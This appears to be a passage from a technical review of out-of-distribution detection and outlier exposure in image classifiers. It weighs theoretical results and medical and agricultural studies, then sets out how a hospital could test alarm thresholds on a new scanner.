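In *Know Your Limits* (2021), Ulmer and Cinà study what happens to networks trained on tables of measurements when one measurement grows and the others stay fixed. A hospital can cause such a change by using different units. The same blood sample has a creatinine value about 88 times larger in micromoles per litre than in milligrams per decilitre. Ulmer and Cinà prove that a ReLU network's class probabilities settle at fixed values as the measurement grows. If the class scores also change at different rates, the probability of one class approaches 1.

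The proof assumes that, in the last region, every logit depends on every measurement. This assumption fails, for example, where a boundary between two classes runs parallel to the axis of the growing measurement. In one of the paper's illustrations, it failed at about 6.3% of the plotted points. The illustrations use only artificial two-dimensional data, and the theory doesn't cover measurements with discrete values, such as blood groups. The paper also leaves open whether the theory extends to GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many newer networks use.

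Ulmer and Cinà extend the result to ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They prove that the uncertainty settles at a fixed value, and conclude that these methods cannot detect foreign inputs reliably either. That conclusion goes further than the proof, because the fixed value could be high. If three networks in an ensemble become certain of one class and two become certain of the other, the average is 60% to 40%, which most thresholds would flag. A deterministic model gives no warning once its probabilities settle on one class.

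Hein and colleagues prove that a different design, a network of radial basis functions, whose contributions fade with distance from the training examples, gives every class almost the same probability far from the data. DUQ uses a similar function, but it measures distance between learned features, while the proof applies to distance between inputs. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that DUQ will be uncertain about new slides that have the same features as the old ones.

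### Can a detector be learned at all?

The results on ReLU networks concern one design. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked more generally in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any algorithm could learn to detect foreign inputs. They used the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning framework. Roughly, a problem is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough training examples, gets as close as desired to the best possible result with as high a probability as desired.

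Choosing a detector requires assumptions about the foreign inputs. Suppose an algorithm sees only familiar inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The foreign inputs might lie between 2 and 3, or they might also lie between 0 and 1. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm must choose the same detector, although the best detector differs. In the second case, no detector can catch the foreign inputs without raising alarms on familiar ones, however many training examples there are.

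In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) identify a condition that detection must meet to be learnable, and use it to prove that detection can't be learned in several scenarios. They also find that some conditions behind these impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and they offer theoretical support for representative detection methods. Detection may therefore still be learnable in practice, but a claim that it is reliable needs assumptions about which foreign inputs can occur.

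A later paper, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025), distinguishes uniform from non-uniform learnability. In learning theory, uniform learnability generally requires one number of training examples to be enough for every case under consideration, while non-uniform learnability allows the number to depend on the case. Under this weaker requirement, several of the negative results become positive, and the paper gives algorithms for every learnable case. A hospital might find the weaker guarantee less useful, since it may not know which case it faces and therefore how many images would be enough.

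Fang and his co-authors also study a different problem from the one at hospital B. Their foreign inputs come from classes absent from training. A slide from a new scanner shows classes the algorithm was trained on, so an algorithm that solved their problem perfectly could accept every such slide, including those it misdiagnoses.

### Two kinds of uncertainty in one number

Li and colleagues argue that no scoring rule can correct the mismatch between label uncertainty and out-of-distribution (OOD) uncertainty, because either can be higher than the other.

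Label uncertainty can be high on familiar images and low on unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network can be justifiably uncertain about which one to name. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images from unseen classes, uncertainty scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%. In another experiment, a small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks. Neither experiment involved training on outliers.

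Outlier exposure only partly resolves the problem, as the formula for the ideal output shows. With two classes, the network outputs a confidence of 0.725 both for a familiar slide whose true class probability is 0.725 and for an image that is equally likely to belong to either dataset and has a class probability of 0.95. An extra class would separate these two cases, but it would not separate the familiar slide from one made by the new scanner, because $p(i|x)$ is close to one for both.

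Li and colleagues object that the trained network can still choose only among the known classes. They also doubt that it can recognise foreign data unlike its training outliers. This doubt is consistent with the theorem, in which everything the network learns about foreign data is relative to the outlier set.

### Outlier exposure and accuracy under changed conditions

Li and colleagues also tested how outlier exposure affects the labels themselves. They trained one set of CIFAR-10 classifiers normally and another with outlier exposure. Both sets used ResNet-18, a small network design, with 100 epochs of training and three random starts. The outliers were TIN-597 images, and the outlier penalty had a weight of 0.5.

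In this experiment, detection improved on most test sets with unseen classes but not on MNIST's handwritten digits. Li and colleagues attribute the exception to how much the digits differ from natural photographs.

Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% across three datasets that show the CIFAR-10 classes under changed conditions. STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain photographs from other sources, and CIFAR-10-C contains artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 test images. Only the nine STL-10 classes that are also in CIFAR-10 were used. A hospital that added this training to get a warning signal could therefore get more wrong diagnoses under new conditions.

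Accuracy on familiar images would reveal little of this problem. Li and colleagues report that outlier exposure significantly reduced that accuracy too, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found almost no loss on CIFAR-10, and Zhang and colleagues, whose software Li and colleagues adapted, found a loss of only about half a point. Neither of the last two comparisons measured how outlier exposure affected accuracy on changed images.

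The theorem doesn't imply any loss of accuracy. Mixing a prediction with the uniform distribution preserves the order of the classes, so the most probable label stays the same unless $p(i|x)$ is exactly zero. But when $p(i|x)$ is small, the best class leads by so little that a small error in the network's logits can change the label. Suppose one of ten classes has an ordinary probability of 0.95, the other nine share the rest equally, and $p(i|x)$ is 0.01. The ideal output then gives the best class 10.9% and each of the others 9.9%.

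The choice of outliers may have made this more likely. TIN-597 comes from ImageNet, as do STL-10 and most of CINIC-10. An ImageNet photograph of a truck could therefore resemble the outliers in style even though it shows a known class, and training would push its probabilities towards uniform. This overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10-C consists of altered CIFAR-10 images. Repeating the experiment with outliers from other sources would show how much of the loss is due to the overlap.

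If the same mechanism operates on tissue slides, outliers that share the new scanner's colours and sharpness may lower the network's confidence but also lead it to predict the wrong label.

### Premises a defender can reject

Li and colleagues conclude that using supervised classifiers to detect unfamiliar inputs is fundamentally mistaken. A defender of outlier exposure can accept their experiments but dispute some of the reasoning behind that conclusion.

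The premise that a classifier's probabilities contain information only about labels fairly describes the goal of ordinary training, but after outlier exposure the ideal output also depends on $p(i|x)$. Li and colleagues ask for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, and $p(i|x)$ leads directly to such an estimate for the distribution of the training outliers. The remaining disagreement is about whether those outliers represent what will arrive later. Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic in many applications, such as autonomous driving. It is more plausible for a hospital whose stray inputs are mostly misfiled scans of other organs, since the hospital can collect plenty of those. It is least plausible for scans from equipment that the hospital doesn't yet own.

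A defender of the signal could also argue that an alarm doesn't need to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones if it only sends images to a doctor, who should review both. By that argument, alarms on ImageNet photographs with several valid labels are reasonable. The argument doesn't cover the dogs classified as trucks, because those images would not be flagged for review.

Whether some of the evidence shows a failure depends on what counts as one. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its training sentences came from many genres, while the sentences treated as unfamiliar came only from image captions, in a dataset called SNLI. A softmax confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted 95.6% of the captions, so confidence did not distinguish the two. But SNLI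 uses the same three labels, so this is a changed-conditions shift. High confidence is a fault only to the extent that the model's answers were wrong, and the comparison reports detection rates but not accuracy on SNLI.

Ensembles and Bayesian methods try to measure uncertainty about the weights, but whether this uncertainty can detect unfamiliar inputs is also disputed. Li and colleagues argue that it is the wrong quantity for the task, because it vanishes with unlimited familiar data even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They demonstrate this with a single linear layer on fixed features, where every example helps to determine the same few weights. In a more flexible model, data in one region need not determine the predictions in another. For example, an exact Gaussian process whose kernel fades with distance stays uncertain far from its training examples, however many there are elsewhere.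 This counterargument applies to a new scanner only if the features place the new slides far from the old ones.

Developers choose network structures and alter training images so that predictions stay the same when irrelevant details change. A pathology team, for example, might vary the colours of its slides during training so that the classifier ignores differences in stain. The better this works, the less the classifier's probabilities can reveal that the stain has changed. Developers could leave the classifier alone and detect the change another way, for instance with a separate program that compares the colours and sharpness of incoming slides with those of the training set. This program could detect the new scanner but could not identify which of its slides the classifier had misread.

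## What happened in hospitals and in the field

Researchers have tested uncertainty scores on CT scans, ultrasound images, tissue slides, brain scans, skin photographs and apple leaves. Most of these tests used models trained without an outlier set, so they show how ordinary and distance-based scores behave after a change of equipment but are only indirect evidence about outlier-trained models. Two studies tested outlier exposure, one on skin photographs with ink marks and one on apple leaves, but neither used images from a new scanner, stain or hospital.

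### How equipment changes an image

A CT scanner passes X-rays through the body and computes cross-sections from what reaches the detector. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies four settings that change how these cross-sections look. The last two columns give its values for familiar and changed scans.

| Setting | Effect on the image | Familiar scans | Changed scans |
|---|---|---|---|
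| Pixel spacing | Smaller spacing keeps finer detail but can amplify noise | 0.976–1.172 mm | 0.805–0.969 mm |
| Exposure time | Longer exposure generally reduces noise | 1,000 ms | 1,831–2,289 ms |
| Slice thickness | Thicker slices have less noise but blur edges | 2 mm | 2.5 mm |
| Tube current | Higher current usually gives cleaner images | 300 mA | 305–490 mA |

X-ray photons arrive at random, so a detector element that should receive $N$ of them typically receives $N$ plus or minus $\sqrt{N}$, a relative noise of $1/\sqrt{N}$. At the same tube current, a 2,000-millisecond exposure collects twice as many photons as a 1,000-millisecond one, which lowers the relative noise by about 29%. The network therefore receives different numbers for the same tumour. Reconstruction software also changes these numbers, because it can produce a sharper or smoother image from the same measurements.

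Tissue slides vary for other reasons. Thin tissue is almost transparent, so technicians stain it, usually with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other tissue pink. The shades depend on each laboratory's procedure. The scanner's lamp and sensor also affect the colours, and file compression can remove fine detail. Ultrasound images depend on the machine, the operator's training and the patient's body mass index.

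### Survival predictions from CT scans

Zhao and colleagues measured how such changes affect predictions, using scans taken between 2005 and 2017 to plan radiotherapy for 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer. For each setting, they trained models on scans from the larger group of values and tested them on 100 familiar scans and 100 from the other group. To predict when an event such as death or the return of the cancer will happen, the models give a probability for each of eight time intervals.

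The measure of accuracy is the concordance index, or C-index. Of two patients whose outcomes can be compared, the one with the higher predicted risk should have the event first:

$$C = P(r_i > r_j \mid T_i < T_j)$$

Here $r$ is the predicted risk and $T$ is the time until the event. A C-index of 0.5 means chance-level ranking, and 1 means a perfect ranking. Each cell below gives the C-index on familiar scans, then on changed ones.

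| Predicted event | Pixel spacing | Exposure time | Slice thickness | Tube current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.73 → 0.69 | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.74 → 0.68 |
| Local failure | 0.72 → 0.60 | 0.64 → 0.60 | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.74 → 0.60 |
| Regional failure | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.81 → 0.61 | 0.74 → 0.58 | 0.69 → 0.64 |
| Distant failure | 0.71 → 0.68 | 0.89 → 0.59 | 0.72 → 0.68 | 0.76 → 0.65 |

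Accuracy fell in all 16 comparisons, by 0.09 on average. It fell even with longer exposures and higher currents, which usually make a scan cleaner. A hospital's existing model can therefore become less accurate after the hospital buys a better scanner.

The largest losses in C-index, for predicting regional failure, are also the least certain. Only 134 of the 2,366 patients had a regional failure, so a test set of 100 would contain about six, and one or two patients could change the C-index considerably. Deaths are more common, at about 33 per 100 patients, and the C-index for predicting them fell by at most 0.06. The familiar and changed scans also come from different patients, who may differ in more than their scanner settings.

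The team then tested ten uncertainty scores, none of them trained on outliers. Averaged over all settings and outcomes, softmax confidence separated changed scans from familiar ones with an AUROC of 52%. The energy score had an AUROC of 43%, so changed scans tended to score as more familiar than the familiar ones.

The energy score failed because survival models use their logits differently from classifiers. Most patients survive the early intervals, so training pushes the logits for those intervals to low, negative values. On changed scans the logits move back towards zero. Suppose a familiar scan gives eight logits of −3 and a changed scan gives eight logits of −1. At a temperature of 1, the energies are about 0.92 and −1.08. Low energy is supposed to mark familiar inputs, so the changed scan looks more familiar than the familiar one. This reversal may not occur in a classifier.

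Zhao and colleagues propose a score based on the *hazard*, the probability that the event happens in an interval if it has not happened before:

$$h(t_i) = \frac{P(T=t_i)}{P(T\ge t_i)}, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_i \big(h(t_i)-\bar h(t_i)\big)$$

The average hazard on the training data, $\bar h$, is the same for every patient, so subtracting it doesn't affect the ranking, and the score ranks patients by the total hazard the model predicts for them. A familiar scan of a very ill patient can therefore be scored as more unfamiliar than a changed scan of a healthier one. The score's average AUROC was 58%, the best of the ten scores but still close to chance.

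Even good detection would not have shown where the predictions were worst. Across the 16 combinations, the hazard score's AUROC was almost unrelated to the loss of accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Some changes that did serious harm were hard to detect, and some that were fairly easy to detect did little harm.

### Fetal ultrasound and the decision to abstain

*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* compares the two uses of a score more directly. The main classifier sorts fetal ultrasound images into four standard views (abdomen, brain, femur and thorax). Its training images come from SONAI, a private collection made with advanced scanners. The two test sets are BCNatal, from another site with similar scanners, and a set from African clinics with fewer resources and less advanced scanners.

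The study covers eight ways of estimating uncertainty, and none of them trains on outliers:

- softmax entropy
- the same entropy after temperature scaling, a calibration step
- an extra output that predicts the loss
- an extra output that predicts whether the answer is wrong
- DUQ
- DDU
- Monte Carlo dropout
- a light form of ensemble, with several output layers on one network

With every method, accuracy fell from SONAI to BCNatal and again to the African images.

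The researchers suspected that the classifier's own task limits what its uncertainty can reveal, so they also trained networks on the SONAI images to predict other things, including which of three scanner models took the image. They trained 160 networks, one for each combination of four tasks, eight methods and five random starts. With almost every method, scores from the scanner classifiers were the best at detecting images from the two new sources. A network has to use noise and texture to tell scanners apart, but it can ignore them when recognising a femur.

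The results changed when the researchers used the scores to decide which answers to withhold. As in the referral scheme of Band and colleagues, the classifier abstains on the most uncertain images, and the researchers measure its accuracy on the rest. If $A(c)$ is the accuracy on the most certain share $c$ of the images, the summary measure is the area under the accuracy–coverage curve:

$$\text{AUAC} = \int_0^1 A(c)\,dc$$

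By this measure, the view classifier's scores generally did better than the scanner classifiers' scores on both BCNatal and the African images.

An extreme case shows why. Suppose hospital B sends 1,000 images from a new scanner, and the classifier labels 800 of them correctly. A perfect scanner detector gives all 1,000 the same high score, so its AUROC for separating hospital B from hospital A is 100%. But it can't rank the images within hospital B, so abstaining leaves the accuracy at 80% and the AUAC is 0.80. A score that ranked the 200 misclassified images as most uncertain would have an AUAC of about 0.98, even if it couldn't separate the two hospitals.

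The study offers a similar explanation, that a classifier does not necessarily fail on an image from a different dataset. It recommends judging a score by detection if the aim is to notice that the data have changed, and by abstention if the aim is to refer doubtful cases to a clinician.

The view classifier was also by far the best at detecting images from the SONAI scanners that showed views outside its four classes. The scanner classifier was slightly better at detecting such views from BCNatal. The researchers suspect that different probes or settings had made some of the BCNatal images easy to recognise.

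### Slides, brain scans and surgical smoke

The broadest comparison is by Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*. They applied 24 scores to three medical classifiers that had received ordinary training without outliers. Each classifier faced one kind of changed conditions:

- The slide classifier looks at small crops of stained tissue and distinguishes dividing cells, cells that resemble them, and other tissue. The changed crops come mainly from other scanners.
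- The surgery classifier names the instrument in a frame of gallbladder surgery. The changed frames contain smoke from the sealing of tissue.
- The brain classifier distinguishes MRI scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. The changed scans come either from a scanner model held out of training or from T2-weighted imaging, which gives tissue and fluid a different contrast from the T1-weighted scans used in training.

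The table gives the AUROC for separating changed images from familiar ones.

| Score | What it uses | Slides, new scanner | Surgery, smoke | Brain, new scanner or contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Probabilities | 53.4 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Energy | Logits | 54.5 | 32.0 | 33.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | Late features | 58.0 | 34.1 | 98.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Late features | 58.6 | 56.0 | 96.3 |
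| ViM | Late features and logits | 59.7 | 72.4 | 98.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | Early and late features | 99.2 | 65.1 | 100.0 |

Softmax confidence was close to chance at detecting slides from a new scanner. It was well below chance on smoke and the changed brain scans, so the classifiers were often more confident about these images than about familiar ones. The AUROC doesn't measure whether the classifiers' labels were right, so these results don't show whether that confidence was misplaced.

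Misplaced confidence is clearer with unfamiliar instruments. The surgery classifier's average softmax probability was 79% when it labelled familiar frames "grasper", but 94% when it gave that label to frames from robotic surgery on pigs, which show other instruments. Gutbrod and colleagues found that the features of these frames lay close to those of real graspers, which is the feature collapse that distance-based methods try to prevent.

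The clearest success was on brain scans, where nearest-neighbour distance detected the changed scans with an AUROC of 98.8%. If this figure is the simple average of the two groups, neither can be below 97.6%, so the score detected both the new scanner and the different contrast almost perfectly. The same method reached only 58.0% on slides, so a hospital can't assume that a score that detects one new machine will detect another.

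The apparent success in the last row of the table also needs careful interpretation. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the training features, relative to how much those features normally vary. The version in the last row combines distances from several layers, using weights fitted on both familiar and foreign images. The method had therefore been tuned on foreign data, as an outlier-trained model is, although the classifier had not. For slides, most of the foreign sources available for tuning differed from the training data in equipment as well as tumour type, so the fitted weights may have favoured the layers that respond to equipment.

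A comparison between two sources of slides supports this. The method almost perfectly separated the training data from slides that differed in species, cell type, scanner and institution. It did much worse on slides that contained a different cell type but came from the same scanner and institution. The early layers of a network respond to edges, shapes and colours, which change with the equipment. A signal based on these layers can therefore detect a new scanner but may miss an unfamiliar tumour in slides from the original scanner.

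Smoke was difficult for another reason. In frames with moderate smoke, it often covers only the background, while the classifier relies on the instruments. The classifier's features therefore contain little information about the smoke, so a score based on them can't detect it. Gutbrod and colleagues expect smoke to have a stronger effect on a network trained to recognise organs, because it would hide the organs.

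The scores that successfully detected new equipment therefore all used features that still recorded the change. On slides, the successful score used early layers as well as late ones, and on ultrasound images the best scores came from networks trained to tell scanners apart. On brain scans, the classifier's late features were enough. In the fetal ultrasound study, the larger change was also easier to detect, and scores picked out the African images more reliably than the BCNatal images. But scores tied to the classifier's own task were better at finding mistakes. Postels and colleagues had found a similar division in tests with corrupted photographs.

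### Should a new scanner raise an alarm?

Researchers who report these numbers disagree about how a detector should treat familiar classes under changed conditions. Zhang and colleagues, who maintain OpenOOD, want it to accept them, while Gutbrod and colleagues want it to be able to tell them apart from the training data. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that privacy rules limit the medical images available for training, so making a classifier work on every scanner may be unrealistic, and detecting the change can then be more useful.

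*Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (2024) argues that flagging every changed slide conflicts with the aim of building classifiers that work across laboratories. It proposes detecting only the changed images that the classifier gets wrong. By that standard, 58% on slides from a new scanner would not by itself be a failure, because the score should stay low for slides that the model classifies correctly.

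The weakness of this proposal is that a classifier can be right by luck. If glare hides the part of a retina that shows the disease, a correct answer is no reason to trust the next one. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for images in which something has hidden or distorted the evidence, and argues for flagging them whether or not the classifier labels them correctly.

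The disagreement matters less if a hospital separates two decisions. After a change of scanner, an alarm on every new image helps the hospital decide whether to keep using the classifier, but it is useless for deciding which patients to refer, because that requires distinguishing between individual images.

### Ink and colour charts on skin photographs

Anthony and colleagues tested 40 methods, including outlier exposure. They trained their main classifier, which judges whether a skin lesion is malignant or benign, on about 25,000 photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested whether uncertainty scores could detect photographs that contained ink or a chart. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training images, so the study covers unfamiliar objects in the picture but not a new camera.

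Most methods detected red ink better than green, purple or black ink, although red ink looks more like the training images, in which skin lesions are reddish brown on average. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. The researchers named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

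The photographs with red marks might have differed from the others in some unrelated way. To rule this out, the researchers recoloured red, orange and yellow charts black and gave charts in other colours the average colour of a lesion. Detection was still generally better for the lesion-coloured charts.

The researchers also changed the target instead of the artefact. They trained one set of networks to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright. The Mahalanobis distance then detected small bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the heart in every image and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to detect. The differences were only about 4 to 6%, but the reversal is good evidence that detection depends on which features the network has learned to use.

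On skin photographs, the methods did not reliably detect ink marks that made the classifier less accurate. Purple ink lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9, but none of the 40 methods had an AUROC above 75% for green, purple and black ink together, even with the best settings for each. Across ink colours, the correlation between the loss of accuracy and detection by the Mahalanobis distance was only 0.39.

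#### Why a conspicuous colour can go unnoticed

Scores based on intermediate features lost 7.1 points of AUROC on average when the colour differed from the lesion, compared with 1.5 points for scores based mainly on the output. Anthony and colleagues trace this to how the feature-based scores weigh different directions in feature space. If $\mu$ is the mean of the training features, $v_k$ are the directions along which the features vary independently and $\lambda_k$ are the variances in those directions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of features $F$ is

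$$d^2 = \sum_k \frac{\big(v_k^\top(F-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

A shift of 3 units adds 1 to the sum along a direction with a variance of 9, but 36 along a direction with a variance of 0.25. Skin photographs vary naturally in colour, and the directions that best separated one ink colour from another tended to have high variance. An unusual colour can therefore move the features a long way without adding much to the distance.

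Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour before computing the distance clearly narrowed the gap between colours. The researchers found these directions using photographs of colour charts, and the correction also worked on ink. A hospital would still need examples of artefacts in different colours to find the directions. Varying the colours of the training images was less reliable, improving some scores and worsening others. The stronger version lowered accuracy on familiar photographs by 5.5 points.

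#### Outlier exposure on the same photographs

Anthony and colleagues also tested five methods that change how the classifier is trained. One was outlier exposure, with a penalty weight of 0.5 and softmax confidence as the score, and another added a class for foreign images. Both used CIFAR-10 as the outlier set, so the classifiers learned to be uncertain about small pictures of animals and vehicles.

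All five methods had AUROCs between 61% and 73% on colour charts, whereas the best feature-based scores reached about 97% on charts in lesion-like colours. The five ranged from 48% to 68% on ink in other colours. Outlier exposure appears to have reached about 70% on charts in lesion-like colours and 68% on other charts, roughly ten points above softmax confidence from an ordinary network. It appears to have had no advantage over softmax confidence on green, purple and black ink.

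This is the closest thing here to a test of outlier exposure under changed conditions in medicine, and the result is poor. It is not a strong test, though. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues had found it too narrow to help a CIFAR-100 classifier. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels and the skin classifier takes 224 by 224, so enlarged outliers would be blurred, and the network could have learned to recognise the blur. A wider collection of sharp photographs, or one that included marked skin, might have done better.

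The comparison is also biased towards the feature-based scores, because Anthony and colleagues tried many settings for most of them and reported the best one for each kind of artefact, while outlier exposure had a single setting. A hospital couldn't choose the best layer for purple ink without having already seen examples of it, and the choice of layer could erase the advantage for red ink.

### Outlier exposure on apple leaves

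Outlier exposure did much better in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026), a study of plant disease. The classifier sorts photographs of apple leaves, from a full dataset of 15,675, into four disease classes and one healthy class. The outlier set was 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of pictures chosen because ordinary ImageNet classifiers label them wrongly with high confidence. The test images were cars, textures and flowers from datasets the network had not seen during training.

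The table gives the AUROC for each set of foreign images. Balanced accuracy is the average of the five per-class accuracies, measured on familiar leaves.

| Training | Outlier images | Balanced accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax confidence | No | 93.4 | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Five independent outputs | No | 94.2 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 93.6 | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
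| Energy training | Yes | 92.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra class | Yes | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| WOODS | Mixed with unlabelled leaves | 91.6 | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 |

The ordinary classifier was more confident about flowers than about apple leaves more often than not. Outlier exposure doubled the AUROC on flowers without reducing accuracy on familiar leaves. But when the threshold was strict enough to correctly identify 95% of one group, the error rate on the other in the flower test was still 84.7% after outlier exposure, compared with 21.2% after energy training.

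Part of the improvement over the ordinary classifier didn't require outliers. The classifier in the second row replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so all five outputs can be low for a flower, as with DUQ's kernel values. This change alone raised the AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to 79.4%, about three points below outlier exposure. The outliers made a larger difference on cars and textures.

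The extra class gave almost perfect results, but Shah leaves it out of the comparison and treats it as an approximate upper bound because it was trained on labelled foreign images. That reason is hard to accept, since outlier exposure and energy training used the same 1,600 images, also labelled as foreign. The extra class used independent outputs instead of softmax, and its training started from general ImageNet weights, while outlier exposure only adjusted the finished leaf classifier. These differences may explain part of its lead, but a developer with the same outlier set could still get the result.

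WOODS is designed for conditions closer to those in a hospital, which collects unlabelled images, some of them foreign. Its training data mixed the 1,600 outliers with about as many unlabelled leaves. The method trains the classifier to reject as many of these mixed images as possible while keeping errors on known leaves below set limits. It beat the ordinary classifier on all three sets of foreign images but did worse than outlier exposure, and it had the lowest accuracy on leaves. Shah also reports that such constrained methods were unstable to train on a dataset of this size.

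The plant results therefore support the original claim for outlier exposure, that training on one collection of foreign images can help a network detect others. Cars, textures and flowers are different subjects from apple leaves, so this is an unseen-class shift. None of the three sets contains diseased apple leaves from another orchard or camera. One of the five labels would still be correct for those leaves, and the AUROCs in the table don't measure whether the network would become less confident when it chose the wrong label.

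## Testing and monitoring the signal at a new site

Hospital B's staff can't determine from the published results whether a particular signal will work with their camera, so they have to test the signal themselves. Before running the network, they need to decide which photographs should raise an alarm.

### What an alarm should mean

Li and colleagues argue that in many uses, it is better for a model to keep working under mild changes, such as noisy photographs or images from another hospital, than merely to flag them. The best argument for this view is that many alarms are unnecessary. If the network reads 80% of hospital B's photographs correctly but flags every photograph from the new camera, a doctor is sent four correct readings for each wrong one. Improving the network removes some of the errors that an alarm would only pass on to the doctor. The two aims can also conflict, since outlier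 exposure made the team's own classifiers less accurate under changed conditions.

Some changes, however, remove the information a network needs, as when glare hides the damaged part of a retina. Anthony and colleagues call such a task ill-posed and want a detector to flag the image even if the network's answer is right. They also accept that changes range from harmless to disabling, with no agreed boundary between the two.

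The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Li and colleagues defend generalisation only under mild changes. The right response to a photograph depends on whether it still contains enough information for a diagnosis, which hospital B can check on a sample. Two experienced graders could diagnose the photographs independently, without seeing the patients' records. If they agree with each other and with the final diagnosis, the photographs contain the evidence and the developers should train the network to use it. If neither grader can diagnose a photograph, that photograph should trigger an alarm even when the network happens to be right.

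A third view is that an alarm should mean a likely error, whatever the cause. This definition tracks harm to patients most closely, and staff can check the alarms by comparing the network's answers with a doctor's. It also covers borderline photographs from hospital A, which are neither foreign nor damaged. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* found that the scores that best detected new ultrasound scanners were not the best for deciding when to abstain, which is a reason to treat error detection as a separate goal. The drawback is that correct answers the network reached by luck would raise no alarm.

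The table applies the three views to some invented photographs.

| Photograph | Work through mild changes | Flag when the evidence is gone | Flag likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New camera, clear image, read correctly | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| New camera, clear image, misread | Improve the network | Improve the network | Flag |
| Glare over the damage, right by luck | Not a mild change | Flag | Pass |
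| Hospital A, borderline, as likely wrong as right | Pass | Pass | Flag |

For the retina classifier, it makes sense to combine the second and third views. An alarm on a single photograph would then mean that the network has probably misread it or that nobody could read it. A separate alarm, based on many photographs together, should signal that the camera or the patients have changed.

### Testing on hospitals left out of training

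Developers often pool their images and set aside a random tenth for testing. Every scanner then appears in both parts, so the test doesn't show how the signal behaves on a new one. A better test leaves out a whole hospital at a time. With data from five hospitals, a developer can train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat this until each hospital has been the test site once. Scanner models also need to be left out in turn, because two hospitals may own the same scanner model.

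Sites with familiar equipment are also worth testing, because accuracy in the fetal ultrasound study fell even at the site whose scanners resembled those in the training data.

The developer must also keep the held-out hospital out of every other choice, including the outlier set, the score and the threshold, or the result will be too optimistic. For example, when Li and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance from only the most useful directions in feature space, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But they needed the foreign images to find those directions, and directions that helped with one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

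For each held-out hospital, the report should include the AUROC and the error rate among the images that pass without an alarm. If the network misreads a share $e$ of all images, the signal flags a share $f$, and a share $q$ of the flagged images are misread, the error rate among the passed images is

$$r = \frac{e - fq}{1-f}.$$

AUROC alone can't give this number, because it doesn't depend on the threshold or on how many images the network misreads. The report should also give the result for each hospital separately, since a good average can hide poor results at one hospital.

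Even if the signal works well at every held-out hospital, there is considerable doubt about the next one. If a sixth hospital is no different in kind from the first five, the chance that the signal does worse there than at any of them is one in six. Lowering that chance to 5% requires 19 held-out hospitals. The calculation doesn't cover a camera released after the test, because it may be different in kind from the cameras tested.

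### Setting a threshold: a week at hospital B

Suppose hospital B takes 2,000 photographs in a week and the network misreads 400 of them. The signal flags 200 photographs, of which 100 are misread. Doctors review the flagged photographs and correct the mistakes. The other 1,800 pass without review, and 300 of them are misread, an error rate of 16.7%, compared with 20% without the signal.

| How the hospital picks 200 photographs for review | Errors caught | Errors among the 1,800 passed | Error rate among passed |
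|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 40 | 360 | 20.0% |
| With the signal | 100 | 300 | 16.7% |
| With a perfect ranking of errors | 200 | 200 | 11.1% |

The signal is clearly better than chance, since half of the photographs it flags are misread, compared with a fifth of all photographs. It still misses three quarters of the errors. Even a perfect ranking would miss 200 errors, because the network misreads 400 photographs and doctors review only 200.

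Lowering the threshold catches more errors but takes more of the doctors' time. If half of the additional alarms were also correct, doctors would have to review 667 photographs to bring the error rate among the rest down to 5%. In practice they would probably have to review more, because the share of correct alarms usually falls as the threshold drops. At some point it makes more sense to stop using the network until someone has improved it.

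Hospital B can choose its threshold in three ways. It could keep hospital A's threshold, which takes no work but may flag far too many photographs or far too few. It could flag a fixed share, such as the most uncertain 10%, which keeps the workload predictable but doesn't limit how many errors go unflagged. The third option, and the only one that shows how many errors will go unflagged, is to run the network for a few weeks without acting on its answers, have doctors diagnose every photograph, and choose the threshold from the results.

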